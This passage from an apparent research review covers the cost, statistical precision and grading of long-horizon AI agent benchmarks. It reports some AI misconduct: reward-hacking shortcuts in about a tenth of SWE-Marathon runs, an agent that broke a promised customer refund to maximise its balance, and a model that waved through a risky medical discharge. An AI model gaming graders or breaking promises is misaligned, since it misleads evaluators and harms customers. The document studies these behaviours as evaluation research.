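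A larger budget doesn't make every run succeed, though. When Desai and colleagues compared attempts at the same project, the fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Agents that get stuck often repeat themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. But 31% of the failures Desai and colleagues classified were timeouts, on projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Some of those agents might have finished with another day, but the published pass rates can't show how many.

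### Uncertainty from a small number of projects

High costs lead testers to use few projects, which makes the results less precise. If an agent succeeds on 30% of n independent projects, the standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n).

If an agent completes 30% of 20 projects, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 50%. With 100 projects and the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 21% and 39%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 320 projects, and timing three people on each at $12,000 per project would cost nearly $4 million.

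Repeating attempts is much cheaper than writing new projects, but it adds less information. Each agent in SWE-Marathon made five attempts at each of 20 projects, and Desai and colleagues base their error bars on the number of attempts. For an agent that passes 30% of 100 attempts, this gives a standard error of under five percentage points. But an agent that fails a project once will often fail it again. If attempts at the same project have a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the 95% interval is roughly 14% to 46%.

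The smaller error bars are appropriate for predicting how an agent would do on the same 20 projects again. But a claim that an agent is general concerns projects outside the test, so the number of different projects matters most. The MirrorCode leaderboard has the same limitation. Each model makes 90 attempts, but these cover only 15 programs, each attempted three times in each of two programming languages, so the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 90.

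### Four ways to save money

MirrorCode saves money by reusing existing software, and SWE-Marathon does so by including only 20 projects. The team behind the command-line test Terminal-Bench went further and made each large project a separate test, called a Challenge (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Li and colleagues produced 30 of their 77 tasks with an automated procedure. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) used programs to generate all 1,050 of its tasks.

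| Test | Design | Best result | Does the agent know the full goal in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | 25 existing programs to rebuild | Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% | Yes, down to the exact output |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 large software projects | No agent passed more than 30% of attempts | Mostly, though graders also judge the user interface of some products |
| Terminal-Bench Challenges | Three separate projects | On one, 96.4% of the easier tests and 20.5% of the harder ones | It has the tests, but two projects have no natural finish |
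| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 tasks, 30 of them from an automated procedure | GPT-6 Astra earned at least 95% of the marks on 37 | Only partly in the 30, where it must work out the goal from examples |
| SkillHorizon | 1,050 generated business tasks | Grok 4.6 completed 71.8% | Yes |

SWE-Marathon covers more kinds of software work than MirrorCode, from writing a C compiler to building a copy of the workplace chat program Slack. The instructions specify what the finished product must do but not how to build it. Most projects include tests that the agent can see and use while it works. Its main trade-off is lower precision. It also still costs so much to run that Desai and colleagues recommend it for occasional checks of leading agents rather than routine use during development. Groups with small budgets may not be able to afford it.

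Terminal-Bench's organisers expect each of its Challenges to cost an entrant $1,000 or more and estimate that a team of experts would need months to solve one. They set no time or resource limits. Entrants run their own agents, so the organisers avoid most of the running costs. Entrants submit the finished work with full logs, which must show that nobody helped the agent. The agent gets the tests at the start, which makes the goal clear but also lets it tailor its work to them.

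The early attempts, from June 2026, lasted 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make the Rust compiler any faster. It also failed to write a correct single-file program of under 25 kilobytes for running a large language model. Anthropic's Fable 5 got further on a program for drawing 3D graphics without a graphics chip, and the two percentages in the table come from that attempt.

Solving one of these projects would show that an agent can do such work, but would give little evidence of how often it would succeed. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate from 2.5% to 100%. A battery for general AI would need many Challenges from different fields, which would bring back the cost of writing them.

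Li and colleagues' automated procedure starts from a working scientific or engineering tool, such as one that simulates how sound travels in a room. They run the tool with different settings, show the agent six of the results and keep three for grading. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way. This is closer to an open-ended project than MirrorCode is, because the agent can't test its guesses on the original tool. But the task still has a right answer, and the agent never has to decide what would be worth building.

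These generated tasks were easier for the best model, GPT-6 Astra, than the older ones. It solved 24 of the 30 generated tasks, taking a median of 26 minutes, but only 13 of the other 47. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came entirely from the generated tasks. Automation made tasks cheaper to build, but an 80% success rate leaves little room to measure better agents, and 26 minutes of agent time is far shorter than the 19 days of the longest MirrorCode run.

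SkillHorizon offers more control over length. Liu and colleagues built simulated versions of seven kinds of business work, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Their programs link small jobs so that later ones need the results of earlier ones, and sometimes change the situation midway so that the agent has to redo finished work. A simple rule-based program then completes every task to prove that the task is possible. They measure a task's length by the amount of text this program exchanges with its tools, which ranges from 64,000 to 1 million tokens.

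Grok 4.6's success rate fell from 90.0% on the shortest tasks to 52.4% on the longest. With 210 tasks at each length, a simple 95% confidence interval for the second figure extends about seven points either side. But the tasks come from seven simulated businesses, and results differed greatly between them. On the longest tasks, Grok completed 83.3% of those in logistics, while all five models failed every one in research and manufacturing. Adding a thousand tasks from the same generators would reveal little about how the models would perform in other kinds of business.

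Agents also gave up early. On the longest tasks, in 54% of the failed runs where the agent submitted a final answer, it had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its permitted tool calls. A higher spending cap wouldn't have helped those agents.

The two generated tests rank the models very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of the 77 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Grok 4.6 solved at most 17. In SkillHorizon, Grok came first with 71.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 18.6%. The tests used different harnesses, which may explain part of this, but anyone who had paid for only one test would have wrongly predicted how these models ranked on the other.

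SkillHorizon's length measure is also hard to relate to human work. A million tokens of tool exchanges might represent days of labour for a person, or a few hours with a good script. A rule-based program can finish every task, so none requires the kind of judgment that makes many long projects valuable.

### Replacing projects as agents improve

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, replaced version 1.1 of its coding test with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduced larger tasks. Their model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the old version scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. Version 1.1 was far from solved, but it no longer separated these leading models well.

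Developers sometimes have to replace tasks before a test comes out. Agents mastered many of the early MirrorCode tasks while Adamczewski was still working on it, and Epoch AI now leaves the small programs off its leaderboard. Leaks are a separate risk. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private to limit that risk, but this protects only a small part of the test.

Tests that time people get more expensive to replace as agents improve. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. To keep pace, a set of 50 projects would have to go from 40 hours per project to 400, and the cost of timing three people on each would rise from $600,000 to $6 million. MirrorCode is cheaper to extend because there are plenty of larger programs to rebuild. Adamczewski suggests that the method could extend to programs as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions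 of lines of code, although running agents on it would presumably cost far more than $2,600.

### Whether expensive tests are worth the money

Anson Ho, the host of Epoch AI's podcast, put the pessimists' case to Adamczewski and to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmark work. Developers can spend millions of dollars on a test, and agents may solve most of it within months. Even with unlimited money, a test that takes six months to build may be out of date when it appears.

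Adamczewski replied that a good test becomes more valuable as it becomes more expensive, because knowing what AI can do matters more as AI gets more powerful. If agents had solved every other test, the only team with a harder one would have something very valuable. Burnham suggested comparing the cost of testing with AI companies' revenue. He also pointed to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked at considerable expense. He thinks it stayed useful for about two years.

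Burnham thinks a new test isn't wasted if agents solve it on the day it comes out, because people still learn something about AI that they didn't know when the work began. That is true, but building a test is an expensive way to find out. More practically, he suggests trying a sample task on an existing agent first and abandoning the idea for the test if the agent succeeds.

The objection about time is stronger than the one about money. If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would more than triple during a six-month build, so test developers would have to aim well beyond what current agents can do. More staff would help. Adamczewski, who did most of the engineering on MirrorCode, thinks three engineers would have been much faster. He guesses that AI tools already double his speed.

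Neither developer thinks that a high score settles what an agent can do at work. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected an AI that could answer questions like those in GPQA to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suggested that something about long, complicated work may be inherently difficult to capture in a test. Burnham claimed only that success on MirrorCode shows that an agent can build software up to a certain size from an exact specification, which is useful to know even if most jobs come with no such specification.

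Burnham and Adamczewski also disagreed about testing for AGI. Burnham thought someone could combine enough separate tests into one enormous battery, though it would be very expensive. Adamczewski would rather drop the label and test whichever abilities matter most. The costs favour Adamczewski's approach for now, because a few million dollars could pay for a fairly precise measurement of how well AI does one kind of long project, while the same money spread over 50 occupations would pay for only a handful of projects in each.

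Human grading used to be impractical for tests with a thousand short questions, but Adamczewski thinks it could make sense when a test produces a single large piece of work at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. Ten hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would add only 5% to the cost of a $20,000 run.

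## Scoring a finished project

Ten hours of expert grading adds little to the cost of a $20,000 run, but most tests have far more runs, each costing much less. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 AI systems five attempts at each of 130 long professional tasks, or 19,500 attempts in all. At an hour per attempt, one expert working full time would need nearly ten years to grade them. Testers use four main methods and often combine them.

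| Method | What it measures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Whether the result behaves as a program expects | Passes faults the tests don't cover, and fails valid work that differs from the expected solution |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Which listed requirements the result meets | Misses problems nobody listed, and may count trivial and decisive requirements equally |
| Credit for stages completed | How far the agent got | Rewards partial work that may be useless, and depends on how testers weight the stages |
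| Holistic scoring | Whether the whole result would be usable in practice | Graders disagree, and expert graders are slow and expensive |

### Automatic tests

A set of software tests costs almost nothing to rerun and normally gives the same result each time, but it can still pass faulty work or fail correct work.

Some tests are too weak to catch faulty work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which tougher tests for AI-written software repairs rejected about 20% of the repairs that had passed before. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

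Other tests are too strict. Test makers often reuse the tests that programmers wrote for their own repairs, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that these may check for one specific change instead of any valid solution. For example, if a bug report asks for a warning message and the test requires the original programmer's exact wording, an equally clear warning in other words would fail. According to *SWE-Together* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that many of the remaining tasks rejected working solutions or required behaviour the instructions hadn't specified.

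Long projects probably make both problems worse, because they involve more behaviour to test and more valid ways to produce it. Desai and colleagues deal with part of this by combining methods. For some of their product copies, such as the Slack copy, they run software tests and have an AI agent operate the interface. The attempt gets the lower of the two scores, so an attractive interface can't make up for broken functions.

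### Yes-or-no criteria and the all-or-nothing rule

For work such as a medical note or a credit memo, an expert can instead write a list of criteria for a good result. A grader marks each one yes or no. The testers then decide how many criteria an attempt must meet to pass. The strictest rule requires all of them.

Suppose a project has 50 criteria and an agent meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. It meets 48.5 criteria on average, but it meets all 50 in only 22% of its attempts (0.97^50). To meet all 50 in half its attempts, it would have to meet each criterion about 98.6% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a chain of stages.

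If failures on different criteria aren't independent, we can infer very little about the pass rate from the average. An agent that meets 97% of criteria on average could pass 97% of its attempts, if it fails every criterion in the other 3%, or none of them, if it misses one or two criteria every time.

DAYJOB, which the data company Surge AI published in October 2026, uses the all-or-nothing rule. It has 50 healthcare tasks, which would take a professional an estimated 13.6 hours each on average, and 80 finance tasks, which would take 16.6. Requests are short, averaging 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance. Each task comes with an average of about 20 files in healthcare and 26 in finance, some of them irrelevant, and the agent has to find what matters. An AI judge then opens the finished work, recomputes values where necessary and marks every criterion. The median task has 47.5 criteria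 in healthcare and 57.5 in finance.

The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. The median system passed 0.6% and 2.5%. Finley and colleagues also give pass rates under looser rules, which can be used to check whether scattered small mistakes explain the low scores. The last column below shows the pass rates expected if they do, calculated from the median number of criteria and the success rate per criterion that reproduces the result in the first row.

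| Criteria an attempt must meet | Opus 5.5, healthcare | Opus 5.5, finance | Prediction from independent slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 23.9% | Set to match |
| All but one | 37.8% | 32.9% | Just under 60% |
| At least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% | About 99% |

Scattered mistakes clearly don't explain the results. The best system missed over a tenth of the criteria in more than a third of its attempts. Only about one in six failed healthcare attempts and one in eight failed finance attempts missed just one criterion. Differences in task difficulty would produce this pattern, as would mistakes that each cause many criteria to fail. Even under the 90% rule, the median system passed only 6.4% in healthcare and 10.4% in finance.

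Finley and colleagues describe several such mistakes. In one task, a clinician asks for a reading of lab results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial weakness. The chart also lists slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could be signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible vascular cause but reasoned that it "shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and called the discharge reasonable. The criteria require the note to challenge the diagnosis and recommend urgent transfer to an emergency department that can treat strokes.

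One finance task contains a share price entered in South African cents as if it were in rand, which makes a holding worth about $260,000 appear to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended holding back the fund's reports because of two much smaller pricing errors, and wrote that it had found nothing else to stop their release. Qwen 3.8 Max compared the costs of printing cheques in-house and outsourcing, but counted 2,838 cheques for 2025 instead of 138. It recommended outsourcing, which would cost more at the true volume.

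A client would be right to reject all three pieces of work, however many other criteria they met. But under the all-or-nothing rule, work also fails for a minor omission, and Finley and colleagues don't weight criteria by importance. Lowering the threshold to 95% doesn't solve this, because an attempt at the fund task can give the wrong advice about when to release the reports and still pass by meeting the other 19 of the 20 criteria.

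DAYJOB also has no human baseline. A professional who met each of 50 criteria 97% of the time would pass only 22% of attempts, slightly less than Opus 5.5 does. The low pass rates therefore show that agents rarely produce work that meets every criterion, but not how far agents are from professionals.

### Credit for completed stages

Partial credit avoids treating a nearly finished project like one that the agent barely started. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, used it for a command-line test with 46 tasks, compared with 77 in version 2.0. They divided each task into stages, and a program scores each stage from 0 to 1. If stage k has weight w_k and score r_k, then

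credit for the task = sum of (w_k × r_k) ÷ sum of w_k.

Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, earned full credit on 19.6% of the tasks, at least 95% of the credit on 28.3%, and 51% of the credit on average. The same runs could therefore make the system look weak or fairly capable, depending on which figure a headline used.

Ten of the models never earned full credit, so an all-or-nothing rule would have tied them for last place. Across all the models, 31% of runs earned less than 5% of the credit, 6% earned at least 95%, and 63% fell in between. Kimi K2.6 never reached 95% on a task, but it earned between 75% and 95% on five. Increases in these middle scores could show that agents are improving before any of them finish more projects.

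Average credit is harder to interpret as a measure of useful work. Suppose a project involves loading data, cleaning it, building a model and reporting a forecast, with each stage weighted equally. An agent that gets the first three right but reports a badly wrong forecast earns 75%, although the client can't use the result. If the testers had given the forecast 70% of the weight, the same attempt would earn 30%. Li, Li and colleagues can give the final goal extra weight, but they weight stages equally by default.

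The average also reflects speed. Of the runs that fell short of 95%, 79% ended because the agent reached the time limit, which was usually 90 minutes. In 14 other runs, the agent stopped on its own after earning at least 75% of the credit. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with 80 to 87% of the credit and about 20 minutes left. Li, Li and colleagues blame poor self-checking. They may be right, but the instructions may also have been unclear about what remained, since seven models stopped at nearly the same point.

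*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) scores both the stages and the finished project. The team worked with 13 experts to rebuild 11 real projects that had lasted weeks to months, including financial due diligence and drug-safety reporting. The projects contain 150 subtasks. New documents and client feedback arrive as the agent works, and it has to build on its own earlier files.

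An AI judge grades each subtask against a set of criteria when the agent submits it, then grades the final package the same way. In the final score, the criteria have weights from 1 to 10, and some subtract points for particular mistakes. A few serious errors reduce the whole project's score to zero. This is better than either a strict pass-or-fail grade or a simple average, provided the experts foresee which errors are decisive.

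Claude Opus 5 came first, averaging 79.8 out of 100 for its subtasks and 65.0 for its final packages. All seven systems scored lower on the final packages, and the final score was lower in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project. The two scores use partly different criteria, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much the work deteriorated. The final score includes checks that the files agree with each other and that the recipient can act on them, which subtask scores can't fully cover.

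In one due diligence project, a client corrected a planned payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent, GLM 5.2, recorded the correction in a change note but left the old amount in the payment schedule, so the calculations still used it. A grader who read only the change note would have thought the agent had made the correction.

### Holistic scoring by experts

Holistic scoring can catch problems that nobody put on a list. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared it with automatic scoring by giving an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points).

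METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge (add to the project) as it stood. All four that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The model is now very old, the sample was tiny, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

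METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know who or what had written any of the patches.

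The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some patches for style, but others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

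The 68% is a useful measure of how noisy expert judgment can be. Maintainers may have different standards from their predecessors, and METR's reviewers could not run the usual automated checks. Because there were only 47 human patches, the figure also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars do not include.

Human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to do so, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Newer models may also do better. Neither study covers multi-day projects, and the human patches in the second one changed only about 17 lines on average. A large project gives reviewers more to object to, which could widen the gap between automatic and holistic scores, but it also gives an agent more reason to ask for feedback along the way.

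### The reliability of AI graders

AI graders are much cheaper than experts, and on clear yes-or-no criteria the best ones are about as accurate. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria that people had already marked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria the work met and on criteria it didn't. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7% and human graders 94.5%. On records of coding agents' work, which were about seven times as long, the best model scored 89.4% and human graders 90.5%.

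Peng, Qi and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste, about 6% of the original set, so these results don't measure how well models make holistic judgments. They also found that models are less accurate when they mark several criteria at once, which DAYJOB's judge does. Several other papers have compared their own test's AI grader with people. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) checks whether agents follow written procedures, and *ShellBench* (2026) covers everyday computer tasks. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

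| Comparison | Decisions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader and people, *SkillForgeBench* | 941 | 96% | 0.90 |
| AI grader and experts, Liu, Chen and colleagues | 478 | 93% | Not given |
| AI grader and people, *ShellBench* | 278 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Two groups of people, Peng, Qi and colleagues | 2,458 | 90% | 0.81 |

The figure for *DeliverBench* comes from one agent's work on three projects. In *ShellBench*, people agreed with the grader on 94% of the criteria it passed but only 80% of those it failed.

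Wrongly marking a criterion as failed is especially damaging when a project must meet every criterion to pass. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an agent has met, a perfect project with 50 criteria has a 61% chance of passing. At 5%, the chance is 8%. Criteria wrongly marked as met raise scores, but the two kinds of error don't necessarily cancel out.

Finley and colleagues don't report how often DAYJOB's judge agrees with experts, but the results put a rough limit on how often it wrongly fails criteria that were met. If it did so at random 3% of the time, even a flawless agent would pass only about 24% of healthcare tasks. Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% and certainly wasn't flawless, so the true rate of these errors is probably well below 3%, unless they are concentrated in a few tasks. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is another Anthropic model and might favour models from the same company,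 although it passed none of Claude Sonnet 5's healthcare attempts.

In *SkillForgeBench*, high agreement on single criteria did carry over to stricter scores. In one condition, human graders judged that agents fully completed 28% of the tasks, and two runs of the AI grader gave 28% and 30%. But similar totals don't prove that the graders passed the same tasks.

A grader can also be consistently wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that an AI grader on a customer-service test gave the same grade 98.2% of the time when rerun, but matched the test's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Rerunning the grader would therefore have revealed almost nothing about the disagreement. The same paper cites research in which AI graders detected only 45% of the faults in an agent's earlier steps when the agent's final answer was correct. Testers need experts to check a sample of the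 grades, including grades for work that looks right.

### Reward hacking

Any grader can be a target for reward hacking. Desai and colleagues used an AI model to help audit 1,300 runs of SWE-Marathon. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like reward hacking, and in 10.2% it submitted a result that contained a clear shortcut of this kind. The rate depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted such results in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

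None of the shortcuts the audit found earned any credit. Desai and colleagues had looked for weaknesses in each task before accepting it, restricted what agents could do during a run, and checked the finished work in several ways. Other tests may be easier to exploit. Desai and colleagues cite earlier research that found exploitable graders in more than 15% of the tasks in five major command-line tests.

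The audit can't detect a shortcut that leaves no trace, so 13.8% is a lower bound. Even a few undetected cases can matter on long projects, because honest successes are rare. If 1% of an agent's attempts pass by cheating, they account for 2% of its passes when the pass rate is 50%, but 20% when the pass rate is 5%.

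## Projects with no fixed goal or finish line

Some projects never finish, so they can't be graded by methods that need a finished result. A shop stays open until its owner closes it, and a research team that develops a malaria vaccine will probably start work on a better one. Human completion time can't be used to measure such projects, because nobody completes them. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, METR's tasks, like those in most AI tests, are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified".

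Testers can add a finish line, but the task's length then depends on where they put it. Suppose two people each run a market stall for a year, and one earns $5,000 and the other $40,000, both at a steady rate. If the target is $4,000, the slower trader reaches it in 9.6 months and the faster one in 1.2 months, for a geometric mean of about 3.4 months. If the target is $20,000, only the faster trader reaches it, in six months. Testers using METR's method would discard the slower trader's failed attempt and record a six-month task.

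The example also shows that people differ in what they produce, not only in how fast they work. ErnestScribbler found that differences in speed already make METR's horizons uncertain, even though METR's tasks have an end point. When a project has no end point, testers may learn nothing from speed. Two historians who each spend three years on a book have the same completion time, even if one book changes the field and nobody reads the other.

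The work may also prove valuable only long after it ends. Number theory had few practical uses until the 1970s, when cryptographers built the RSA system on it. A tester scoring a year of such research by its usefulness would have to wait decades or rely on an early opinion.

Researchers have tried three substitutes for completion time. They give people and agents the same amount of time and compare results, they track a score as the work continues, or they ask experts to judge what the agent produced.

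### Equal time budgets in RE-Bench

RE-Bench gives participants a fixed amount of time to work on each of seven machine-learning research problems. It scores their results on a continuous scale, with 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong reference solution. Wijk, Lin and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in a 2024 paper, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts.

With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents started quickly because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast, but the experts gained more from extra time.

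The 32-hour result is weaker evidence about long projects than it looks, because nobody worked for 32 hours. The researchers took the best of several shorter attempts. The extra human time came from new people starting over, so the comparison could not show what one expert would have achieved by building on the same work for four days. The ratios between scores also depend on the score given to the starting code. A score of 0.4 is four times 0.1, but if the starting code had been given 0.5 instead of 0, the same results would be 0.9 and 0.6, a ratio of 1.5.

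Agents have improved greatly since the 2024 tests, which used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on the five RE-Bench problems METR had kept. People have almost certainly lost their lead at eight hours. No one knows whether they would still lead after a month, and finding out would mean paying experts to spend a month on each problem.

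METR now uses a similar problem. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, one of five tasks METR (2026) chose for testing Claude Opus 5.5, is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest has no natural end because someone can always try for a faster time, but everyone can see who is ahead.

### Tracking a score in EdgeBench

Testers can record how an agent's score changes throughout a run, instead of comparing agents with people at a few time limits. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* does this for scientific modelling, large software changes, computer-checked proofs, games and other work. Its tasks average 57 hours of expert effort, with 320 hours recorded for the longest. Runs usually last 12 hours, but the ByteDance team also ran 80 of the tasks for 28 hours and 18 of them for 72.

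The agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate grader, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or a diagnosis. Many of the tasks have no known best solution, so there is usually something left to improve.

Averaged over many tasks, the scores follow a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here t is the time the agent has spent, S_max is the score it would approach with unlimited time, t_mid is the time it needs to reach half of S_max, and β sets how steeply the score rises. METR's logistic curve has the same form, but it describes how success falls as tasks take people longer, while this one describes how the score rises as the agent keeps working.

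Suppose S_max is 60 points, t_mid is three hours and β is 1. The agent has 30 points after three hours, 48 after 12 and 57.6 after 72, so the last 60 hours add 9.6 points.

The fit is very close even for the 72-hour runs, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Four S-shaped curves fitted the data almost equally well, with typical errors between 0.39 and 0.40 points, and they could predict different scores for an agent after a month. The team also found that the speed at which agents learn during a run has roughly doubled every three months among models released since September 2025. That suggests newer agents reach a given score sooner, but it is weaker evidence on whether they can get past the point where older ones stopped improving.

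*EdgeBench* is a good measure of sustained work, but it has two limits. It records expert effort in hours, which doesn't show what score an expert would have had after 12 hours, so the curve can't show when an agent overtakes a person. The goal is also fixed, even though many tasks have no finish line. The agent never has to decide what would count as a better result, because a grader scores its work.

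### Simulated and real businesses

The *EdgeBench* curves use the best score the agent has reached so far. That makes sense for a program, because the agent can go back to an earlier version. Running a business also tests whether the agent can avoid mistakes it can't undo, such as a bad stock order, and the curves don't measure that.

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business. In the original 2025 version, the agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run lost money, ending at $476. All the models had runs that failed, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. These failures did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so running out of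 room for the history was probably not the main cause.

The second version lasts a simulated year. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000. Later models may well have earned more. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, so the test can still measure large improvements.

A test that scores a business by money, which seems an ideal measure, still has to end at some point. Opus 4.6 promised one customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, reasoning that every dollar counted. Its instructions were to maximise its bank balance, and withholding the refund may even be a good strategy when the last day is fixed, but an owner who meant to stay in business would care whether the customer came back.

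In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses mostly disappeared. The agent used newer models and better tools, and it had to follow procedures such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything. Anthropic made these changes together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

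Employees could still talk the agent into bad ideas. It supported a plan to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that US law bans onion futures. The project covered only one shop, and colleagues who enjoy tricking the agent are not typical customers. But it did expose the agent to people whose behaviour nobody had programmed, which a simulation can't fully do.

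### Carrying experience from one assignment to the next

A person who runs a shop for a year should get better at it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents improve with experience in this way. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments for someone in the same job. Later assignments build on what the agent could have learned earlier, such as how to use a tool or what a client prefers. The agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The model doesn't change during the test, so anything the agent learns has to go into notes, saved procedures or other records that its harness keeps.

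The best of 17 configurations, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The developers take this as a sign that agents struggle to learn from experience. But an agent that learned nothing could get nearly the same results. If it passed every level it reached with a probability of 74.7%, it would complete all five levels in 0.747^5, or 23.3%, of tasks. On average it would pass

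(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) ÷ 5 = 45%

of the levels. The two headline figures are therefore what accumulated failures at a constant rate would produce. They don't rule out learning either, because later levels may be harder and the agent may be getting better at the same pace.

Testers could separate these explanations by giving two copies of an agent the same fourth level, one copy with its records from the first three levels and the other with only the necessary files. Comparing their results would directly measure how much the experience helped. *Continual Learning Exam* allows runs to start at any level, so this comparison should be fairly easy.

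### Expert judgment of open-ended work

Some open-ended work has no score to track. For example, experts have to judge a decision about which experiment to run next. The update by Kinniment and colleagues on AI abilities relevant to AI research includes two tasks of this kind. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers score the designs. In the other, models score philosophical arguments, and their scores can be compared with people's scores.

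Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since a design could be good enough to discuss at a meeting but not worth building. Together, the two findings suggest fast improvement from a low level.

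A count of zero is stronger evidence the more attempts there were, but Newsroom America doesn't give the number. A model that produced a useful design one time in ten would produce none in ten attempts about 35% of the time, but none in 50 only about 0.5% of the time. One useful design in ten might be valuable to a research group if reading the other nine didn't take too long.

Models did worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used that September to test Claude Mythos 5.1. Scoring an argument takes far less time than a research project, so the result measures judgment rather than endurance. Judgment matters in long projects because a researcher makes many such judgments, and a bad one early on can waste months.

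A test of research taste found a similar weakness. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs in which the raters strongly preferred one proposal, and a model has to pick that proposal. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the raters 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

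With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model was probably worse than the researchers and may have been little better than chance. The test also measures only agreement with experts, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have led to good research. A model with better judgment than the raters would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

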